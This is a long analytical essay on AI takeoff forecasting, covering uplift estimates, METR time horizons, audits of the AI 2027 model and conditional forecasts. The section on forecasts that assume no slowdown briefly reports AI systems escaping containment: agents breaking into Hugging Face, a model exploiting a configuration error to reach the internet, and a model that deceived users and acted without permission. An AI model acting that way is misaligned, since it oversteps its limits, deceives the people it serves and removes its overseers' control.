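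The disagreement about today's uplift moves the forecast date by 31 months, with everything else in the model fixed. This is partly because the figures are from different times, but if 1.04x describes the end of 2025 and 4x describes April 2026, the two forecast dates are still more than two years apart. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound and reaches 2x by weighing the trial, the staff survey and another researcher's private estimate, so the forecast starts from his judgement about which evidence to trust. Putting the staff's more recent figure of 12x into the same formula gives an Automated Coder in under four months.

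Small errors in measured uplift matter most when uplift is low. Raising the estimate from 1.04x to 1.2x brings the forecast date forward by almost a year, while the same 0.16x increase from 2x to 2.16x brings it forward by about a month. Setting the endpoint at 32x uplift, the median in the project's full model, adds only three and a half months.

The 5-month doubling time is also partly a judgement. The Anthropic surveys imply about 2 months, since a rise from 1.25x to 4x multiplies AI's contribution, the part above 1x, by 12. The project lengthens this to about 3.5 months because the final survey followed the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo uses 5 months, partly because he defers to colleagues who think progress is slower. Starting from 2x, a 3.5-month doubling time would give 15 months instead of 21.

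The project argues that exaggeration by staff doesn't affect the doubling time much unless their exaggeration has grown, and this is roughly right. If the first survey was accurate and the last one reported twice AI's true contribution, the surveys would still imply a doubling time of under 3 months. But a constant exaggeration does affect the starting value, and therefore the date.

### Uplift across a whole company

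A takeoff model also needs an estimate of how much faster the company as a whole is improving its AI. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic, with access to internal test scores and staff. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast as it had before October 2025.

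At about the same time, staff were reporting a 12x speed-up from AI, while the company's overall progress had sped up by about 2x. Both figures could be right, because an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips to test it, and may spend much of the week on work that AI barely speeds up. A modeller who used the staff's figure for the whole company would overstate its speed-up by a factor of about six.

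Even the causes of the 2x speed-up are disputed. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI agents were still too weak to have helped much. Anthropic may have had the same one-off acceleration a year later. METR considered explanations such as new data or a research breakthrough, and thought they might account for how the speed-up started but not for why it lasted.

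Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

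### Time horizons

The time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, but harder to relate to the inputs a takeoff model needs. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public AI models, doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). These figures are for self-contained tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, at a 50% success rate. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for 27 hours or can do whatever a person can do in that time.

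Estimates of long time horizons are also imprecise. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early in the year, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate, horizons take 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long a person would need for them. The November update added longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Models did less well on the judgement tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

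METR acknowledges that real work differs from the benchmark. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* discusses several of the differences: on the benchmark, a program scores the results, nobody else is working on the same thing, and mistakes usually have minor consequences. OpenAI's figures for its own research suggest how much these differences matter. The November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 46% of real research tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of those lasting four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Despite this fast progress, the agents still failed more than half of these tasks, which were far shorter than 27 hours.

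Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, while a company's own experts might do it up to ten times faster. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this isn't enough to explain the gap. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

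If the gap at OpenAI stayed at 33-fold, it would amount to about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate. A forecaster could allow for that by requiring a longer horizon. Naam argues that the gap is widening. That would be worse, because the models would also have the growth rate wrong, but his evidence is only a few months of data from one company.

Forecasters must then decide what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, and they don't agree on one. A software engineer's job isn't one enormous self-contained task. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required for the Automated Coder, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). That change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. The AI Futures Project has since said that the milestone may not correspond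 to any finite horizon.

The choice matters a great deal. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, they reach a working month (about 167 hours) after nine or ten months, a working year after 22 months and three working years after 28. Those are horizons at 50% success, so meeting Kokotajlo's 80% requirement would take longer.

### Evidence on AI doing AI research

The evidence on whether AI can do AI research itself is mixed, partly because different results bear on different preconditions.

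A researcher who can tell in advance which idea will work needs fewer experiments, so skill at picking ideas affects whether research labour can replace compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues showing that AI can predict which of two research ideas will do better on benchmarks, in some cases beating human experts. If AI can rule out weak ideas before anyone tests them, a shortage of chips will slow research less. But researchers will still need large experiments if the benefits of some ideas only appear at full scale.

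The judgement tasks in METR's November update are evidence on whether AI can do all of the research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports.

Reinforcement learning has driven much of AI's progress in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to use for work whose success is difficult to define or slow to confirm. AI could therefore be good at comparing two given research ideas but poor at deciding what to study next. Under Amdahl's law, the tasks it can't do could limit how much the whole process speeds up.

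Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up its research mainly by assisting the people who still direct it, not by contributing on its own, though METR saw some signs that this would soon change. METR also found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or better algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months (findings quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). This gives some support to leaving such limits out of a takeoff model, but METR isn't confident about it. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

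### Falling pretraining loss

Evidence about returns to research has come from OpenAI, which published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on part of its own codebase. (It also proposed the measure as a yardstick for pacing AI development, which Anthropic's chief science officer weighs up in Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.)

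In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If ideas for better training were running out, one would expect the decline to slow.

Putting a sevenfold acceleration into a takeoff model would be a mistake, though. Loss depends on compute and data as well as algorithms, so a modeller would need to know how much compute and data went into every model before estimating r. In a footnote to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation. It adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

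The earlier line may also have been unusually flat. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. This explanation fits the data fairly well, since GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years before. If so, part of the steep fall comes from OpenAI catching up, and the fall should slow once it has. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that it held back only a small amount of text for the test (thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Given what the new models can do, at least some of the improvement is probably real, but the 7.1 is not an estimate of AI's effect on research.

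### What companies could measure instead

Companies already hold much of the data that modellers are missing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics that would help. Records of how researchers spend their time would show which tasks AI hasn't taken over. The split of compute between uses and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff would help show whether companies are replacing labour with chips. Chan and colleagues also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, which a single figure for uplift can't show.

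Companies could fairly easily report headcount, the distribution of compute and capital's share of spending, but tracking researchers' time would take more work. Outsiders could estimate headcount and compute from public sources. The proposal is for governments to set up confidential reporting for commercially sensitive data, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. OpenAI's November report already covers how its researchers divide their time, how many experiments they run and how much the company spends on agents relative to staff. No single metric tracks automation perfectly, so Chan, Padarath and their co-authors recommend reading several together. For example, if researchers spent less time coding but headcount and the number of experiments stayed the same, it would be hard to tell from the time records alone whether research had sped up.

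## Several models that fit the same evidence

Better data from companies would give modellers more accurate numbers for their equations, but wouldn't necessarily show that the equations were right. More accurate numbers can't fix a structural error, which is a mistake in the form of a model, such as a missing cause or the wrong kind of curve.

Forecasters usually handle uncertain numbers by giving each one a range, running the model thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges, and reporting the spread of results. Li and colleagues calculate what the growth equation gives if the returns to research vary over a range based on one published estimate. Growth blows up in 74% of cases. Among those, the median time until it does is 17 months, and 15% take more than five years. Every case uses the same equation, in which better software speeds up research immediately. With a fixed delay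 of even one day before improvements take effect, growth blows up in none of the cases. Trying more values for the returns to research would not reveal this, because the original equation has no delay.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The AI 2027 timelines supplement is a well-documented case because a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through its code and published a long audit in June 2025.

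The simpler of the supplement's two methods extended METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder, meaning AI that can do the work of a leading company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. Lifland thought this would take a horizon of ten working years, while his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. Both used horizons at 80% success and started from 15 minutes. They gave a 40% to 45% probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, and most of the remaining probability to ordinary exponential growth.

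If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. However many doublings there are, their lengths never add up to more than 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon after t months is

H = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.58

which is infinite at 45 months. It is the same kind of curve as von Foerster's population hyperbola, raised to a power.

The forecasters stopped the curve at a finite horizon, so the infinity didn't directly enter their results, but it still made the starting point almost irrelevant. Starting from 15-minute tasks, the curve takes about 37 months to reach tasks that take ten working years. If AI could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, which are 60 billion times shorter, the curve would take about 45 months. On an exponential with a constant 4.5-month doubling time, that lower starting point would add more than 13 years. When someone ran the full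 simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The date when the model reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% rule. The forecasters gave the doubling time a range but fixed the 10% with little explanation. At 5%, the model would reach infinity after seven and a half years, and at 20%, after less than two years.

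The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. They think each doubling gets easier as AI becomes more capable, so a weaker AI would start further back on the same curve. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the commentator thezvi similarly argues that the model was meant for AI that could already do tasks lasting minutes, so it's no surprise that it breaks when someone starts it with nanoseconds. This is a fair answer to the thought experiment, but it also means that the forecast rested mainly on the assumed shape of the curve, which makes the evidence for that shape important.

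### The case for the curve

The shrinking delay between training and releasing models is a reason to expect slower growth, not faster growth as the supplement argued. If the delay has shrunk from seven months to one, recent models appear earlier on a graph of release dates than they would have before, so the graph overstates how fast the companies progressed internally. Lifland agreed to remove the argument, and thezvi also sides with titotal on it.

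The supplement also cited a recent speed-up, with horizons doubling every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months since 2019. The authors now accept that this was weak evidence for their curve, because a one-off move to a faster exponential would look the same.

They now think they should have given superexponential growth more weight, and they have more confidence in two other arguments for it. One is that long projects draw on the same general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can work reliably for a year has less left to learn before it can work for two. Titotal doubts that this holds for AI, because it has far more examples of short tasks to learn from than of long ones.

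The other argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon can't grow exponentially all the way there. Whether this argument works depends on what a horizon measures. If it measures difficulty, such as the number of steps in a task, there may always be tasks too hard for any AI. But if it measures how long a person would need, an AI could eventually beat people at tasks of every length. METR's horizon is based on human time, so the argument probably holds.

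But the argument shows only that growth has to speed up at some point, not that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last or that the speedup starts at 15 minutes. Lifland guesses from his coding experience that the effect becomes substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months, and the formula seemed too aggressive to him at short horizons. The team tried other curves but found none that was both as simple and a better fit to his intuitions, so it kept this one for the December 2025 model. In that model's median setting, each doubling takes 8% less time than the last.

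Titotal also asks what would drive the original curve near its end, where it goes from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. A company's chips, data and staff would barely change in that time. AI's help with research can't explain the jump either, because the model adds that separately to every run. As a result, even the runs labelled "exponential" grow faster than exponentially. Titotal suspects that the model counts some of the same acceleration twice.

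Wider ranges for the other numbers wouldn't necessarily have made the forecast more cautious. Suppose 45% of runs are superexponential and nearly all of them finish first. The overall median then falls among the fastest ninth or so of the exponential runs. Widening the range of doubling times makes those runs faster, so the median date moves earlier. Thezvi agrees with titotal that the model needed more uncertainty, but points out that adding it makes both very early and very late dates more likely.

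### Where the code and the text differed

Running a model backwards is an easy way to check its structure, because people already know roughly what happened. Titotal did this with the part of the code that models AI speeding up its own development. In that code, AI research started at about 1.1 times its unaided speed and, with Lifland's settings, reached 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrived. The code multiplied the speed by the same factor for each equal step of progress, so halfway there the speed was about 3.1 times the unaided rate. Run backwards with Jurkovic's settings, the same rule gives about 0.6 times for 2022, which would mean that year's AI made researchers much slower.

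Lifland had meant to apply the rule only to AI's contribution, the part of the speed above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Applied that way, the rule gives a speed of about 1.9 halfway and never less than 1 in the past. The error was structural, because no reasonable estimate of AI's speed-up at either end would have repaired the original rule. The authors accepted that it was a bug, and fixing it made the median date nine months later.

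The supplement's preferred method began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. The text presented a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. The fitted curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's entry ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The fit also depended on a guess that scores would level off at 2.0. If the ceiling had been 1.4, AI would never have reached the target of 1.5.

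The authors said that the fit had informed their entries, and they edited the text to make this clearer. They defended using judgement to adjust a fitted trend, but agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point and left it out of the next model. Titotal withdrew a claim that the write-up had omitted the hand-entered dates altogether.

Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander also shared versions of a graph to show new AI models landing close to AI 2027's predicted curve, but the timelines model hadn't produced that curve. According to the graph's caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, whereas the model used 10%. The authors later found that a bug had kept the plotted line from following even the 15% rule. They apologised for the bug and added actual runs of the timelines model to the graph. They also pointed out that the model's own central path was lower in 2025, so plotting that path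 would have made the new results look like stronger evidence for short timelines.

The authors paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. The corrections, along with a few small fixes by the authors, moved Lifland's median in the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo consider corrections of this size normal in a young field, and argue that the only alternative to a flawed model is intuition. Thezvi agrees, and thinks titotal is holding a forecast to the standards of physics when people have to make decisions whether or not it meets them. They are right that a flawed model can be better than none, but if a forecast's median can move by 27 months after outsiders check it, the forecast is stronger evidence that an early date is possible than that any particular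 year is likely.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, has a structural assumption that is harder to spot. A user sets the compute needed for all cognitive tasks and for 20% of them, and a fixed rule in the code sets the compute needed for other percentages.

Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than they had thought, but leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks unchanged. The rule then cuts the compute needed for the easiest 5% of tasks by a factor of about 12. In the model, investment surges once AI can do 6% of tasks, so the surge comes about two and a half years earlier because the user has become more pessimistic about the hardest tasks. When a critic rewrote the rule so that the requirements for the easy tasks stayed the same, the takeoff in this example lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

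### Six curves through the same points

Even a model without bugs has to assume some shape for its curve. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both fit almost equally well. By 2030, one gives an infinite time horizon and the other gives a few months.

Titotal then drew six curves, each with a story about which data points to trust, and didn't endorse any of them. The table gives the dates when each curve reaches the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required.

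| Assumption about growth | Reaches 1.5 working months | Reaches 10 working years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, Jurkovic's settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
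| Growth levels off | never | never |

The AI 2027 authors liked this part of the audit and said it would have been at home on their own blog.

Later data have narrowed the choice. In November 2026, METR's horizons for public models went up to 27 hours, and that was at 50% success, so the two curves that reach their targets in 2026 were too fast. METR's long-run pace now looks too slow. Horizons at 50% success were about four times as long as those at 80% when titotal wrote, so the 15-minute starting point corresponds to roughly an hour. Going from one hour to 27 in 21 months means a doubling every four and a half months, not every seven. (METR has changed its tasks since then, so this is only a rough comparison.)

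Steady growth at the faster pace, gentle acceleration, and a levelling off that hasn't started yet all still fit the data, as would a slower superexponential curve. The new data rule out some speeds but don't show whether growth is steady, accelerating or about to slow down, which is what someone worried about takeoff most needs to know.

### Four pictures of automated research

People can disagree in the same way without equations. Toner and colleagues found that participants at the July 2025 workshop often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would go.

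In the explosion picture, AI does more and more of the research, and a productivity gain of perhaps 20% grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but faster progress soon makes it possible to automate them too. The fizzle picture starts the same way, and research may become just as automated, but each round of work produces too little improvement to sustain the next, so capabilities level off fairly early.

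Under the Amdahl's law picture, AI takes over some research work, such as coding and running experiments, but people still do the rest, such as inventing new research programmes or operating data centres. That remaining human work determines how fast research advances. Under the less familiar expanding pie picture, researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of human contribution as AI takes over existing tasks. Progress may be very fast, but people stay central to the research and can still follow it.

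The same equation can produce the explosion, if returns to research are above 1, or the fizzle, if they are below 1. The expanding pie needs a different model, because a model with a fixed list of tasks for AI to automate rules out new tasks. Davidson's model, for example, treats automation as complete once AI can do all the cognitive work that existed in 2022.

All four takeoff models begin with AI doing more of the research and some of the work speeding up. Anthropic describes AI as mainly assisting people who still direct the research, which is consistent with all four.

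Toner and colleagues also found that people who expect fast progress and people who expect a plateau can both explain away evidence against them. In 2025, AI models still struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting a plateau could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone expecting fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer, and predict that they would catch up quickly once it improved. Evidence of progress can also be interpreted both ways. If AI automates more research tasks, people who expect fast progress think this will speed up the automation of the rest. People who expect a plateau argue that AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so rapid progress only means it will reach the harder ones sooner.

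Each of these replies is reasonable and could be true, but it becomes a problem when the person giving it can't name a result that would change their mind.

### What researchers say would change their minds

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty-two of the interviews covered what evidence or milestones to look for.

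Coding came up most often. One professor suggested AI writing 10,000 lines of code without mistakes, and a company scientist wanted to know when AI would reach a 40-hour time horizon. Others would look for a tenfold uplift for AI researchers or a first demonstration of AI doing research by itself, such as discovering a new algorithm.

AI has since come close to some of these milestones and passed others. At METR's latest rate, a 27-hour horizon grows to 40 hours in about two months. Li and colleagues mention that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which is far beyond the competition mathematics that some interviewees had in mind.

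Yet these milestones don't test the sceptics' main doubt, which is whether AI can come up with good research ideas. Fifteen of the interviewees, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with the ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A doctoral student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, which would also make it hard to train AI to produce one. Someone who thinks ideas are the harder part can accept a 40-hour horizon for coding, or a proof that a computer can check, without expecting an explosion.

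Opinions also varied with where people worked. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics were more divided and several saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that talking about an intelligence explosion could get you dismissed as a crackpot. Sceptics added that companies have investors to impress and that people who already believe in fast progress are more likely to join them. An official therefore can't simply defer to the people closest to the work, even though they see more of the evidence.

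Only two of the 25 participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. These shares may not hold for the wider field, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations.

### How early an ideal observer could tell

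If people could quickly tell an explosion from steady growth, it would matter less that they disagree beforehand. Li and colleagues calculate how quickly an observer with unrealistically good information could do this. The observer sees every improvement in AI software as it arrives and knows the exact rate of improvements at the start. They also know that progress is either steady or has been accelerating from the start, and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. They decide once, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

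For small improvements, the number the observer needs to see is approximately

n = 3.19 · ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ = ε · ln(1 + h)

Here h is the size of each improvement, and ε is λ − β, which is 0.39 on the central estimates. Each improvement makes the next arrive e^ℓ times faster. The 3.19 comes from the 5% error rate.

If each improvement makes software 5% better, ln(1.05) is 0.0488 and ℓ is 0.0190, so ℓ^(−2/3) is about 14 and n is about 45. Improvements start at a little over three a month and speed up, so on average the 45th comes after 9.7 months and the explosion after 16.8. By the time the observer can decide, more than half the time before the explosion has passed, software is nine times as efficient as at the start (1.05^45), and improvements are arriving 2.4 times as often.

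| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Months until the decision | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 5% | about 45 | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |

Progress in many small steps gives observers more warning than progress in a few large ones, because each step is another data point. With only a few large steps, most of the available time has passed before there is enough evidence to tell the models apart.

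Real observers know much less. Li and colleagues suggest, but haven't proved, that observers who don't know the starting pace need about 1.6 times as many improvements. In the 5% example, that is 71 improvements, which would take about 12.5 of the 16.8 months. If observers also don't know how strong the acceleration would be, no fixed number of improvements is always enough, because acceleration that is weak enough looks the same as steady growth.

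Outsiders see a new model every few months, not the individual improvements behind it, and may not know how much of the gain came from extra compute. Even counting new ideas requires checking them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, then withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error.

The ideal observer also has to choose between only two possibilities. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is close to the 2.4-fold increase in the example, but a one-off jump could also have produced it. The timing of past improvements might never show which explanation is right. Someone inside a company could look for the cause directly, for instance by giving some teams more AI labour and measuring whether their research speeds up.

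## Conditions and uncertainty that readers do not see

A takeoff model with the right equations and accurate numbers can still mislead readers who only ever see one date from it.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

A conditional forecast holds only if something else is true. Takeoff forecasts usually assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, because the models describe research, not what governments or company boards might decide. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project hadn't settled whether its forecasts made this assumption. Its supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as regulation, but the authors hadn't thought much about it, and some explicitly assumed the opposite. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) announced in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates would from then on assume development as fast as is technically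 feasible. Anyone who compared two of the authors' dates before then may have been comparing forecasts based on different assumptions about slowdowns.

Forecasting on the assumption that nothing slows AI development was meant to be more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. It is more informative for a government deciding whether to slow AI down, which needs to know what happens if it does nothing. But a ministry deciding when to hire AI testers needs a forecast that includes possible slowdowns. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, which means a 50% chance by then if nothing slows development. The ministry might see a 30% chance of a slowdown, and think a slowdown would cut the chance of an Automated Coder by that date to 10%. The overall chance would then be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%.

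The condition was soon tested. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening its safeguards. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Stricter security had also caused "significant costs and delays" to its research. AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) adds that OpenAI's own rules required stronger safeguards before much of the work on Astra could resume.

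In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). This pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it covered the company's internal use of its frontier models as well as their training. That matters for takeoff because researchers can't use a paused model to speed up their work on the next one.

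During the second pause OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This is weaker evidence of a slowdown, because a company going as fast as it could would also drop a version that deceived its users and acted without permission. The model also wasn't among those whose training OpenAI had paused, and the company hoped to train later models from the same base, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

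Taken literally, the condition failed at OpenAI, which said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). But it arguably held, because a company that can't contain a model can't yet train it safely, and the pauses were largely engineering work on containment. The phrase "technically feasible" allows either reading.

The two pauses probably made little difference to the forecast. Together they lasted about 25 days, so even if they had stopped all progress at the company, the delay would have been less than a month. Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates for the Automated Coder were January 2027 and April 2030. The forecast is also about whichever company is in the lead, and METR found that Anthropic was speeding up over the same period.

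Lasting changes could matter more than a pause, which adds only its own length to the wait, because a permanently slower pace lengthens the whole wait. In August Lifland's median was 41 months away, and it would have been 51 months away if new safety rules had made progress 20% slower throughout the industry. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company's requirements were slowing releases, but this could have a much smaller effect than slowing research.

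The AI Futures Project used a looser condition in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Two short pauses at one company probably don't count as substantial. But the post's full title omits the condition and states that the intelligence explosion looks set to happen in 2027 "after all". The post also urges an industry-wide pause. If companies followed that advice, the title would turn out to be wrong, while the conditional forecast would remain untested.

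The condition that nobody steps in is also most likely to fail when AI is improving fastest, so it is least plausible in a takeoff model's fastest runs. OpenAI, for example, paused because its AI models had become good enough at hacking to get out of their test environments.

Forecasters can make a condition visible by stating it in the same sentence as the date and naming an event that would violate it. For example, a forecaster could give a 50% chance by November 2027 "unless the leading companies all stop frontier training for three months or more". An official could then check whether the forecast still applies.

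### The most likely year and the median

AI 2027's authors had later medians than the scenario's title suggested, although 2027 was at or near their most likely year. The two can differ by years because AI can't arrive before today but could arrive many decades from now. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances for a milestone:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
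|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031 | 7% | 60% |
| Later, with no single year above 5% | 40% | 100% |

The most likely year in this forecast, or mode, is 2027, but the median is 2030, the year the total chance passes 50%. Someone who says "2027 is the most likely year" and someone who says "it probably won't happen before 2030" could both be describing the forecast correctly. Real forecasts can be even more lopsided. In August 2026 Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. Lifland's median is less than three years after the 10% date but more than forty years before the 90% date.

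Modellers sometimes report the date their model gives when every setting has its median value. Suppose a takeoff has three independent stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking four. The median for each stage is one year, so a run with median settings takes three years. But the chance that all three stages take one year each is only 22% (0.6³), and the median for the whole takeoff is six years.

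A scenario writer who always chooses the most likely next step would also end up with three years. In the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a reader raised this problem with Kokotajlo's way of describing a mode. One of AI 2027's authors replied that, for timelines, they meant the most likely year of arrival, which avoids the problem for the date. The rest of the story is much less likely than the date. Lifland told AXRP that they gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the AI would develop the particular goals it has in the story.

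News outlets mixed up these dates when the project released its new model. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, lists these errors. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors were once confident that a milestone would be reached in 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the year previously given as most likely with the new model's date at median settings, and also presented a date based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view.

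*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034?"; 一色, 2026) reported a delay of about four years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's had moved by about three and a half. The four-year figure was therefore nearly right for Lifland but much too large for Kokotajlo.

The project accepted some of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It also changed its website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. Forecasters could prevent most of these errors by publishing the 10%, 50% and 90% dates together with the forecaster's name and the milestone. To see how far a forecast has moved, journalists and officials should compare the old median with the new one for the same person and milestone.

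### Agreement among forecasters

An official who finds one forecast doubtful may be reassured when several forecasters agree. How much reassurance this gives depends on whether they would make the same mistakes. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.8 independent ones. However many more the official consults, they will never be worth more than two.

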